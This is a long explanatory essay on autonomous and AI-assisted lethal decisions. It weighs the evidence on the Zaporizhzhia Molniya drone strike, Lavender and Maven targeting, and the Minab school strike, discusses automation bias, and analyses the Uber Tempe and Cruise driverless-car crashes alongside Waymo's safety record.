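Much more evidence exists about the attack of 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone called a Molniya exploded near a gas station in the southeastern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Kramer, who investigated the strike for The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station and that, once it was close, software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building, hit a wall and blew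 up.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence that the drone chose its own target, some of which is stronger than the rest.

| Evidence | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas | A pilot steering by radio | A drone flying to fixed coordinates |
| None of the group of about six sent out radio signals | A pilot watching live video by radio | A drone flying to fixed coordinates |
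| Each carried a small Nvidia computer | A very simple drone with no image recognition | A computer used only for navigation |
| The memory held pictures of the terrain | Reliance on satellite navigation alone | Whether software chose the target |
| The code showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack | A drone that could only fly to coordinates | Whether that code chose the target on 6 July |

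The last row is the main evidence that the drone chose its own target. The other findings show only that no pilot was steering by radio, which is also true of an ordinary cruise missile. Investigators could read the code because the computer was unencrypted, and they say it included targets such as propane tanks. If they read it correctly, this is the strongest forensic evidence yet that a drone has killed someone after choosing its own target.

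But the investigators belong to one side in the war, and outsiders have seen only some of what they found. Officials showed The New York Times the wreckage of two other drones that had failed to explode. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, a model that costs a few hundred dollars and is widely available from resellers. That doesn't establish what the computers did, and The Insider notes that Ukrainian intelligence found the same model in a Russian cruise missile. Meduza observes that the Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. An independent laboratory with a copy of the code could resolve much of this uncertainty.

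Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely right, the case doesn't quite fit the picture of a robot hunting people, because the drone was aiming at an object and killed the three people by missing it. Russian operators chose a working gas station in a city, where people were certain to be, and the software only chose a spot within it. The operators would bear most of the blame if they had used an unguided rocket, and it's hard to see why using this software should reduce their blame. Those who want to require AI in weapons hope it will spare lives, and the drone's camera might in principle have helped do that, but investigators described software that looked for things to hit rather than people to avoid.

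Even Ukrainians who accept that the strike was autonomous have different views of it. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told Kramer that "machines are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the same drone "a preprogrammed tool". Both descriptions can be true, because people decided in advance what kind of target the drone should attack and the software selected the specific one.

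Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's recently ousted defence minister, told The New York Times in late July that Ukraine's armed forces were also testing systems that select targets independently, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza adds that there have been no reports of deaths. The only evidence for the Ukrainian tests is Fedorov's word, with no wreckage or video. His account is still harder to dismiss than a manufacturer's boast, because he had just run the ministry, has little reason to invent the tests, and was admitting something that seems to conflict with Ukraine's official position on human approval.

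### Why autonomy is hard to prove

Someone who sees a drone dive at a truck can't tell whether a pilot is steering, software has taken over after a pilot picked the truck, or software picked the truck as well. The same drone may be capable of all three. A Ukrainian brigade uses a drone called the Bumblebee, made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, that can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). An antenna in the wreckage of such a drone would not prove that anyone had used its radio link.

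The best evidence would be a record of what the software detected, what it chose and whether anyone approved. A piloted drone usually leaves a partial record, the video at the pilot's end. As Small Wars Journal notes, a drone without a link may leave no operator logs and no video, and the explosion may destroy its computer. This makes the attacks that most need checking the hardest to investigate. Zaporizhzhia is unusual because several drones failed to explode and nobody had encrypted the computer. An army that wanted to hide what its drones were doing could easily encrypt their computers.

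Most of the people who know whether a drone chose its own target have reasons not to be fully truthful about it. Manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy to attract buyers or play it down to avoid condemnation. Governments accuse their enemies of using autonomous weapons and are vaguer about their own use. An army can also falsely blame software for a strike that an officer ordered. This makes the norm difficult to enforce, since other states can hardly punish a breach they can't establish.

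It also helps explain why journalists and experts keep announcing the first autonomous killing. In 2021 KPBS reported that the attack in Libya might have been the first. In June 2026 New Scientist called the Ukrainian test the first, in a headline reproduced on the website of one of the academics it interviewed (Oxford Internet Institute, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). Two months later, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that experts believed the deaths in Zaporizhzhia were the first that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, more cautiously called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

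These claims mostly don't contradict one another, because each has a different qualification. The Ukrainian test involved soldiers and rests on the manufacturer's word, the Zaporizhzhia strike involved civilians and rests on wreckage, and the Libyan case may not have involved a death. If any weapon that selects its own target counts, the earliest cases predate the Harpy and include the homing torpedoes of 1943, or even mines. Assessing the evidence for each case is therefore more useful than looking for a single first one.

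### How often the software would be wrong

Suppose a drone flies over an area containing 1,000 people, of whom 50 are combatants. Its software correctly flags 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. These figures are invented, but a manufacturer could advertise them as evidence that the software is accurate.

The software flags 45 of the 50 combatants and 5% of the other 950 people, which is about 48. Fewer than half of the 93 or so people it flags are therefore combatants. If ten such drones each attacked one flagged person at random, they would on average hit about five people who were not combatants.

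As with Patriot over Iraq in 2003, the software has many more chances to be wrong than to be right. In general, if combatants make up a share *p* of the people in the area, the software flags a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then:

share of flagged people who are combatants = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Keeping the same software and changing only who is in the area makes an enormous difference.

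| People in the area | Combatants flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are combatants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 combatants, 950 others | 45 | about 48 | 49% |
| 500 combatants, 500 others | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 950 combatants, 50 others | 855 | 2 or 3 | more than 99% |

Test results from an empty training ground or a trench line are therefore a poor guide to how a weapon would perform in a town. For nine out of ten of its flags to be correct in the first row, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 190 non-targets, instead of one in 20.

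Vehicles are easier to identify when they look distinctive. Few civilian vehicles resemble a tank, so the software might wrongly flag only one in 1,000 of them. Among 1,000 vehicles including 50 tanks, it would then flag 45 tanks and about one other vehicle. This much better result supports the ICRC's view that weapons aimed at people need stricter rules than weapons aimed at military objects. But much of the advantage disappears when the target is a supply truck or a van, because armies use the same models as civilians use. The photograph that opens Axe's article shows a Ukrainian drone about to hit a Russian van. Correctly identifying a vehicle also doesn't establish who is inside.

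The last row of the table is roughly the situation people have in mind when they defend autonomous drones on a front line that civilians have fled. The calculation favours the drone there, but "combatant" includes people it should not attack. The drone's own side has soldiers nearby who look much like the enemy's from above. The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and software that labels them as enemy soldiers would count as accurate even though nobody may lawfully attack them.

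The same calculation applies to human pilots, and a tired pilot with a blurry picture might wrongly flag more than 5%. A fair comparison would need error rates for pilots and software in the same places, and neither army has published them. The table also leaves out one advantage of pilots, who can circle, look again or ask someone else when they are unsure. Thousands of drones running the same software, by contrast, may all make the same mistake about the same kind of farm vehicle.

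Molfar argues that even an error rate of 25% would hardly matter militarily, because drones are so cheap that an army can make up for the errors by sending more. That is probably right if an error only wastes a drone, but if drones mistakenly attack civilian targets such as buses, sending more of them increases the harm to civilians.

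## Human approval of targets proposed by software

An army can truthfully say that a human is in the loop if a person approves the targets its software proposes. How much that person really decides depends on what information they can see and how long they have to review it.

### From data to strike

Suppose an army is bombing a city and wants to find the militia members who live there. It has phone records, drone video and informants' reports on most of the residents, including a plumber. He has changed phones twice this year and moved house three times because of the fighting. He is also in a messaging group with a known fighter because they live in the same building.

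Software trained on the records of known fighters compares a plumber's records with theirs and gives him a score of 83 out of 100. A senior officer has set the cut-off at 80, so his name goes on a list. Another officer approves it, and an aircraft bombs his house.

| Stage | What the approving officer sees | What the officer could check, given time |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A short summary | Whether the records are recent and belong to the right man |
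| Score | The number 83 | Which records raised the score, if the software can show them |
| List | One name among hundreds | How many known civilians score above 80 |
| Approval | A name, a photograph and an address | Recordings of his calls, informants' reports, a second analyst's opinion |
| Strike | The roof of a house | Whether he is at home and who is with him |

The middle column would look the same if the plumber were a fighter, so an officer who checks only that column can't discover the mistake. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm research institute, warns that the human can become "a passive approver" in this way. The senior officer who set the cut-off arguably decided more than the approving officer. Lowering it to 70 would add many people who resemble known fighters less closely, so more of them would be on the list by mistake.

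### Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, is the best-known account of such a system. In it, six Israeli intelligence officers described a program called Lavender that scored Gaza residents on how likely they were to be militants. They said that in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, the army relied on the program almost completely and it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

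Officers did not have to check why the Lavender software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was male (Longreads (2024)). According to the investigation, the army had checked a sample by hand and knew that about 10% of Lavender's choices were errors.

If officers had checked everyone on the list at that pace, the arithmetic would be:

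37,000 checks × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

37,000 people × 10% = 3,700 people marked by mistake

One person working full-time works 206 hours in about five weeks. Checking that a target is male would remove any women from the 3,700 but none of the men. Even if half of the 3,700 were women, which is unlikely because the software learned from male fighters, 1,850 men would remain. This calculation is only an illustration, since the officers did not say that the army checked all 37,000 people this way or bombed them all.

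According to The Conversation, Israel also used a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") to propose buildings as targets, and one called Where's Daddy? to alert officers when a man marked as a target returned home, often to his family. Where's Daddy? made the 20-second check even less adequate, because confirming that the target was male did not show who else was in the house.

The Israeli military denied most of this. It said it does not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

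Later evidence has cast doubt on the report that checks took 20 seconds. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and conclude that the reports of checks lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike.

Neither account is firmly established. The six officers were anonymous, but they had worked with these systems, and a rule that analysts must examine each target doesn't show that analysts did so in the first weeks of the war. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the approving officers are less to blame, and more of the responsibility falls on the commanders who decided how much doubt to accept. A man wrongly identified as a target would still be in just as much danger.

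### Maven and the war in Iran

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort drone footage. Google left that project after its employees protested. Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications on one screen, where an officer can pick a target, choose a unit and weapon to strike it, and send the order (Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Since late 2024 it has also included Claude, Anthropic's language model. Commanders can use the two together to list targets by type, rank them by importance, and get a new list within minutes of a damage report.

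By March 2026 every US regional command was using Maven, and the Pentagon was making it a permanent programme with its own funding, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then.

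The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, as Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports, and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. The Pentagon has not disclosed how many people reviewed them. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war an Army corps with Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting staff that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If everyone on a staff of either size worked twelve hours a day and did nothing but review targets, each target would get this much human attention:

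| Staff | First day (1,000 targets) | Average day (about 340 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 2,000 people | 24 hours | 70 hours |

Even the small staff would have much longer than 20 seconds, and Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had also reviewed targets before the war. But 14 minutes is hardly enough time to obtain and study a new satellite photograph, and doing so would have mattered greatly in the town of Minab.

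On the first day, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school there. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The site had once been part of a naval base, and American records still described it as a military facility. Investigations have since described several missed chances to discover the error:

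- An intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
- The databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", sources told CNN (Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).
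- Maven recommended the site for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in its recommendations. This comes from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review who spoke to Bloomberg, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) recounts.
- Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. The Pentagon had cut the staff of its civilian protection centre from 40 to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026).

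How far AI was to blame is still disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" rather than new technology. This is compatible with what Bloomberg's sources said. People had left the record wrong for years, and the error could also have misled staff using paper maps. Maven then recommended the site alongside many others, on a day when commanders were in a hurry. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

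David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision to strike the school. He is probably right, but human approval did not protect the children.

Much less is publicly known about the US operation in Venezuela in January 2026. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* names it as another large operation in which the Pentagon used AI, but does not report that software proposed targets there.

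The formal rules may be changing too. Bloomberg reported on 25 June 2026 that the Pentagon had approved a new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The text remains unpublished. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a business blog's account of Bloomberg's report, quotes a reference to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It infers that commanders would no longer approve each strike ("in the loop") but would supervise strikes that the software begins ("on the loop"), with perhaps only seconds to veto one.

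The quoted words support a weaker conclusion because they only describe a kind of system, one that would include a missile defence battery in automatic mode. Without the full text, we cannot know whether the doctrine lets commanders use such systems against people. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". If officials now count someone who only monitors as in the loop, they have narrowed what supervision involves while still using the same phrase.

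### How readily people accept a machine's advice

Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades, along with its opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as an algorithm or a human analyst, and as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

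People who knew least about AI changed their answer after the algorithm's advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with moderate knowledge and 16% among those who knew most. People seem to become more trusting as they learn a little about AI, then more careful as they learn more. These rates include people who were right to follow good advice, so they measure reliance on the machine more than bias.

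In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer for themselves. Across all the easier trials with an algorithm, whether its advice was right or wrong, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% and the cadets in 3.9%. The researchers estimated, using a statistical model, that when the advice was wrong, the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%.

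Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Some participants may have done so because they were confident in their first answer, which the experiment can't distinguish from distrust of the algorithm.

The cadets' results are encouraging, and training may be part of the reason. But their task was easier than real targeting in two ways. They gave their own answer before they saw the algorithm's, whereas an officer with a target list sees the software's answer first. They could also look at the wings and tail, while nobody can tell from a photograph whether a man is in a militia. The experiment could not test whether people overlook things the software omits, such as a school.

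Research on automation bias outside the military gives mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks like those they do at work. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to check the software's advice. An officer approving a strike has a strong moral reason to check, but may have little practical incentive if superiors count approvals and nobody looks for mistakes.

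Better software may not solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who approves everything proposed by software that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, and may reasonably come to see checking as a waste of effort.

### The moral crumple zone

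The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the blamed person similarly shields the system and its designers from blame. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The plant's operators and the flight's pilots took much of the blame, although the design of the automation had contributed to the failures.

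The officer who approves targets is clearly at risk of becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over. The Pentagon told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". This is sensible as law, but it matters a great deal who in the chain takes the blame. An Army board recommended a reprimand for an officer after a Patriot battery shot down a Navy jet in 2003, and prosecutors in Arizona charged the backup driver of a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. Neither the officer nor the driver had designed the system or decided how people would supervise it.

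Elish's idea fits American air strikes less well, because nobody has often taken the blame for them. The New York Times obtained military records of strikes in Iraq and Syria that killed civilians by mistake. In one, the "unknown heavy object" that a man was dragging turned out to be a child. In another, a supposed car bomb was a family fleeing the fighting. None of the cases the Times describes led to a finding of wrongdoing. Software could make this worse by giving everyone involved another thing to blame.

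### The case for the software

Those two mistakes also support the other side of the argument, because people made them by misreading what they saw. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, adds the 2015 strike on a hospital in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and the 2021 strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. It is therefore unfair to compare the software with a careful officer who has plenty of time, because the alternative is often a tired officer who has already decided what a blurry object is.

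Software can also look for reasons not to strike. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want to compare target lists automatically with public sources such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. Such a check might well have found the Minab school, and a computer could run it on every target in seconds. This is the strongest argument for using software in targeting. A program that only raises objections has the same moral advantage as a shell that can turn away from a bus, because it doesn't choose whom to kill.

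Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for harm-prevention features in AI tools, "so they don't get them". Even when a tool does give warnings, they are useless if a commander can ignore them. Before the Minab school strike, software issued alerts about old intelligence, but people overrode them. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says that these alerts were built into the Pentagon's own target-development platform.

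There is little evidence yet that target-proposing software has made strikes safer. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no sign that it reduced civilian harm. Harm increased, but President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes there that year, so the increase can't be attributed to Maven. Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. A helicopter attacked it, killing two men and maiming a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven's detection led to an attack on three civilians.

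### What would make approval real

An army that wanted its officers to decide, and not merely to sign, could do several things.

- Set a minimum time for each check and let it limit the number of strikes. Ten officers who each work ten hours a day and need half an hour per target can approve at most 200 targets a day. If commanders want 1,000, they need fifty officers.
- Give the officer evidence that the software did not use. If phone records produced the score, more phone records are poor confirmation. A recent photograph or an informant's report would be better.
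- Record how often officers refuse. If 10% of proposals are wrong and officers refuse 1%, at least nine out of ten mistakes are getting through, even if every refusal is correct. A low rate of refusal is reassuring only if someone has independently measured the software's error rate.
- Slip known false targets into the list. Airports test baggage screeners by adding pictures of weapons to their X-ray images, and the same method would show whether officers notice a school.
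- Keep a record of what the software proposed and what the officer saw. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants military AI to be traceable and explainable for similar reasons.
- Investigate afterwards. Lewis considers this more important than whether a human or a machine made the decision, because otherwise nobody learns whether the tools help. Months after Minab, the Pentagon had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, according to Cohen. An official said that a separate investigation had replaced it. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) proposes a rule that would require a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

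Most of these measures would slow an army down, and speed is the main reason to buy the software. But losing some speed may matter less than it seems. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace of strikes with military success. By July, the head of Central Command was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued into late November.

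## How driverless cars make decisions that can kill, and their safety record

A driverless car revises its decisions many times a second without anyone approving them, whereas an officer who approves targets has at least a few seconds to think about each one. Most of the car's decisions are trivial, such as how much room to leave a parked van, but the same software decides whether to brake for a child.

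### The driving cycle

Companies keep most of the details of their software secret. Much more is known about the system Uber was testing in 2018, because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined it after the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Other systems differ in detail but go through roughly the same cycle.

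1. Sense. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) scan the surroundings. Uber's lidar could detect objects more than 100 metres away.
2. Classify. The software labels each object. Uber's labels were "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bicyclist" and "other".
3. Predict. From the label and the object's movements so far, the software works out where it may go next. It expects a vehicle to stay in its lane, for example.
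4. Compare. The software generates possible paths for the car and gives each one a cost. A path costs more if it is likely to end in a collision, break a traffic rule or jolt the passengers.
5. Act. The car steers, accelerates or brakes to follow the cheapest path, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose a man is standing at the kerb ahead of a driverless car, looking at his phone. Engineers have set the penalty for hitting a person at 10,000 points (an invented figure), and the software multiplies this by the chance of hitting him.

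| Option | Chance of hitting him | Cost of that risk | Cost of discomfort, delay and being hit from behind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at the same speed | 1% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Slow down gently | 0.1% | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Brake hard | 0.01% | 1 | 80 | 81 |

The car slows down gently, because that option has the lowest total. If the engineers had set the penalty for hitting a person at 1,000 points, the totals would be 10, 16 and about 80, and the car would pass him at full speed. The same would happen if the software underestimated every chance in the table by a factor of ten.

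Engineers make much of the lethal choice months in advance, when they set the car's penalties and thresholds. They have never thought about the particular person in the car's path, but they have decided how much risk to that person is acceptable for a smoother ride. They can't just make the penalty for a collision enormous, because the car would then brake hard for shadows and other drivers would run into the back of it. In newer systems, neural networks learn much of this from recorded driving, so there may be no readable list of penalties, but engineers still choose what the networks learn from and how to score them.

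Trolley dilemmas, in which a car must choose between two victims, hardly ever arise. Braking is nearly always the best option, and a car that detects two people early enough to compare them can usually stop for both.

### Stopping in time

The main argument for letting software make these choices is that it reacts faster than a person. The distance a car needs to stop is:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

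At 30 mph a car covers 13.4 metres a second. In the table, the car is assumed to brake at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, for a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead.

| | Reaction time | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driver | 1.5 seconds | 20 m | 33 m | 30 mph |
| Quick driver | 1 second | 13 m | 26 m | 21 mph |
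| Automated system | 0.3 seconds | 4 m | 17 m | Stops 3 m short |

An ordinary driver hits the pedestrian before the brakes start to slow the car. No human could intervene in time to help, and a rule requiring a person to approve the braking would cause deaths.

If the pedestrian steps out only 10 metres ahead, however, the automated car still hits them at about 22 mph despite its fast reactions. An ordinary driver who had noticed someone about to cross and already slowed to 20 mph would stop in 19 metres and miss the pedestrian in the table. Anticipating danger can therefore help as much as reacting quickly, and the software benefits from its 0.3-second reaction time only if it recognises the danger at once.

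### The death in Tempe

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe at a point with no crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's self-driving system was approaching at 44 mph, with a backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. By the formula above, a car that reacted in 0.3 seconds could have stopped in about 34 metres. The NTSB reconstructed what the system did instead.

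| Seconds before impact | Label | Where the software expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
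| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her label, it treated her as a new object and discarded its earlier measurements of her position, although together they showed her walking steadily across the road.

With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software recognised an emergency, which triggered a feature called "action suppression". This delayed braking for one second to give the software time to check whether the danger was real, or the backup driver time to take over. The car did not warn the driver that the delay had begun. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. The engineers had capped braking at 7 m/s², and if that could not prevent a crash, the system did not brake hard to make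 the crash less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. A car that started braking at 7 m/s² 0.3 seconds after recognising the emergency would have hit her at roughly 26 mph.

Uber added the delay because it reasonably feared false alarms. In the previous 18 months its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the Uber. Making one person the only protection during that second was much less reasonable. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car's standard braking system avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

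Vasquez was looking down for about five of the last six seconds. She looked up a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat and she was reading work messages on another phone, according to Newsday (2023). The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs.

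An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, as Wamsley reports in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Vasquez, the car's safety driver, was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The backup driver is often cited as an example of the moral crumple zone, but she fits it only partly, because she could have braked. Still, Uber's choices left Herzberg's safety dependent on one bored person. The company had recently cut the crew of each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. In under a year, its managers had also caught 18 backup drivers breaking the rule against phones. The NTSB calls long spells of distraction a typical effect of supervising automation. Patriot crews and targeting officers have the same weakness.

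After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the software keep an object's history when its label changed, and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg.

### The Cruise crash

An empty car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 and then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from reports that Cruise commissioned.

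The woman was crossing against the signal when a human driver in the next lane hit her and knocked her into the Cruise car's path. She entered its lane about 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. At 18 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs just under 5 metres to stop, so the system had about 0.2 seconds to react. It took about half a second, and the car hit her at almost full speed. Cruise's reports accept that the car would have avoided her if it had braked immediately.

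A better driver might have slowed earlier. Almost five seconds before the impact, the software had predicted paths for the woman and the other car that were consistent with a collision. But it did not account for collisions between other road users, so the car kept accelerating.

The dragging was worse, because the car had already stopped, and a human driver who had felt the impact would have got out to look. The car's software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after side impacts. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car drove on with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph until it detected that a wheel was slipping.

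Cruise's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, left out the fact that its car had dragged the woman. In November 2024 the company admitted that the report was false and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise met the agreement's conditions for three years. The charge covered only the false report, not the decisions that injured the woman.

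### What remote staff can do

When a driverless taxi's software cannot reliably determine what to do, it can request help from people the company employs. They can look through the car's cameras and help interpret an unusual scene, such as a blocked street. Waymo, the largest of these companies, calls this "remote assistance" and says an outside audit found its programme in line with the industry's best practices.

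Remote staff can do almost nothing in the last second before a crash. They could help only if they were already watching the car. Even then, if they took the usual 1.5 seconds to react, and the video and their command took another 0.3 seconds to travel, a car at 30 mph would go 24 metres before it began to brake. That is more than the distance to the pedestrian in the stopping-distance table.

Cruise had nobody continuously watching its cars. Its remote staff were contractors in Arizona, more than a thousand kilometres away, and they connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without their approval. They could probably have prevented the dragging if it had waited for them. People are therefore out of the loop during an emergency, in the sense used for weapons, but a driverless car's designers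 can put a person back in the loop once it has stopped. Stopped cars will then sometimes block traffic while someone looks at the video.

### Waymo's record

Cars run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares how often its cars crash with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash in which something touched its car while the car was driving, whoever was at fault.

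| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone died or was seriously injured | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Anyone was injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers is largest for pedestrians, the people a car is most likely to kill. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an estimated 93 for human drivers. The difference is smaller for rear-end crashes that caused injuries (88 compared with an estimated 169).

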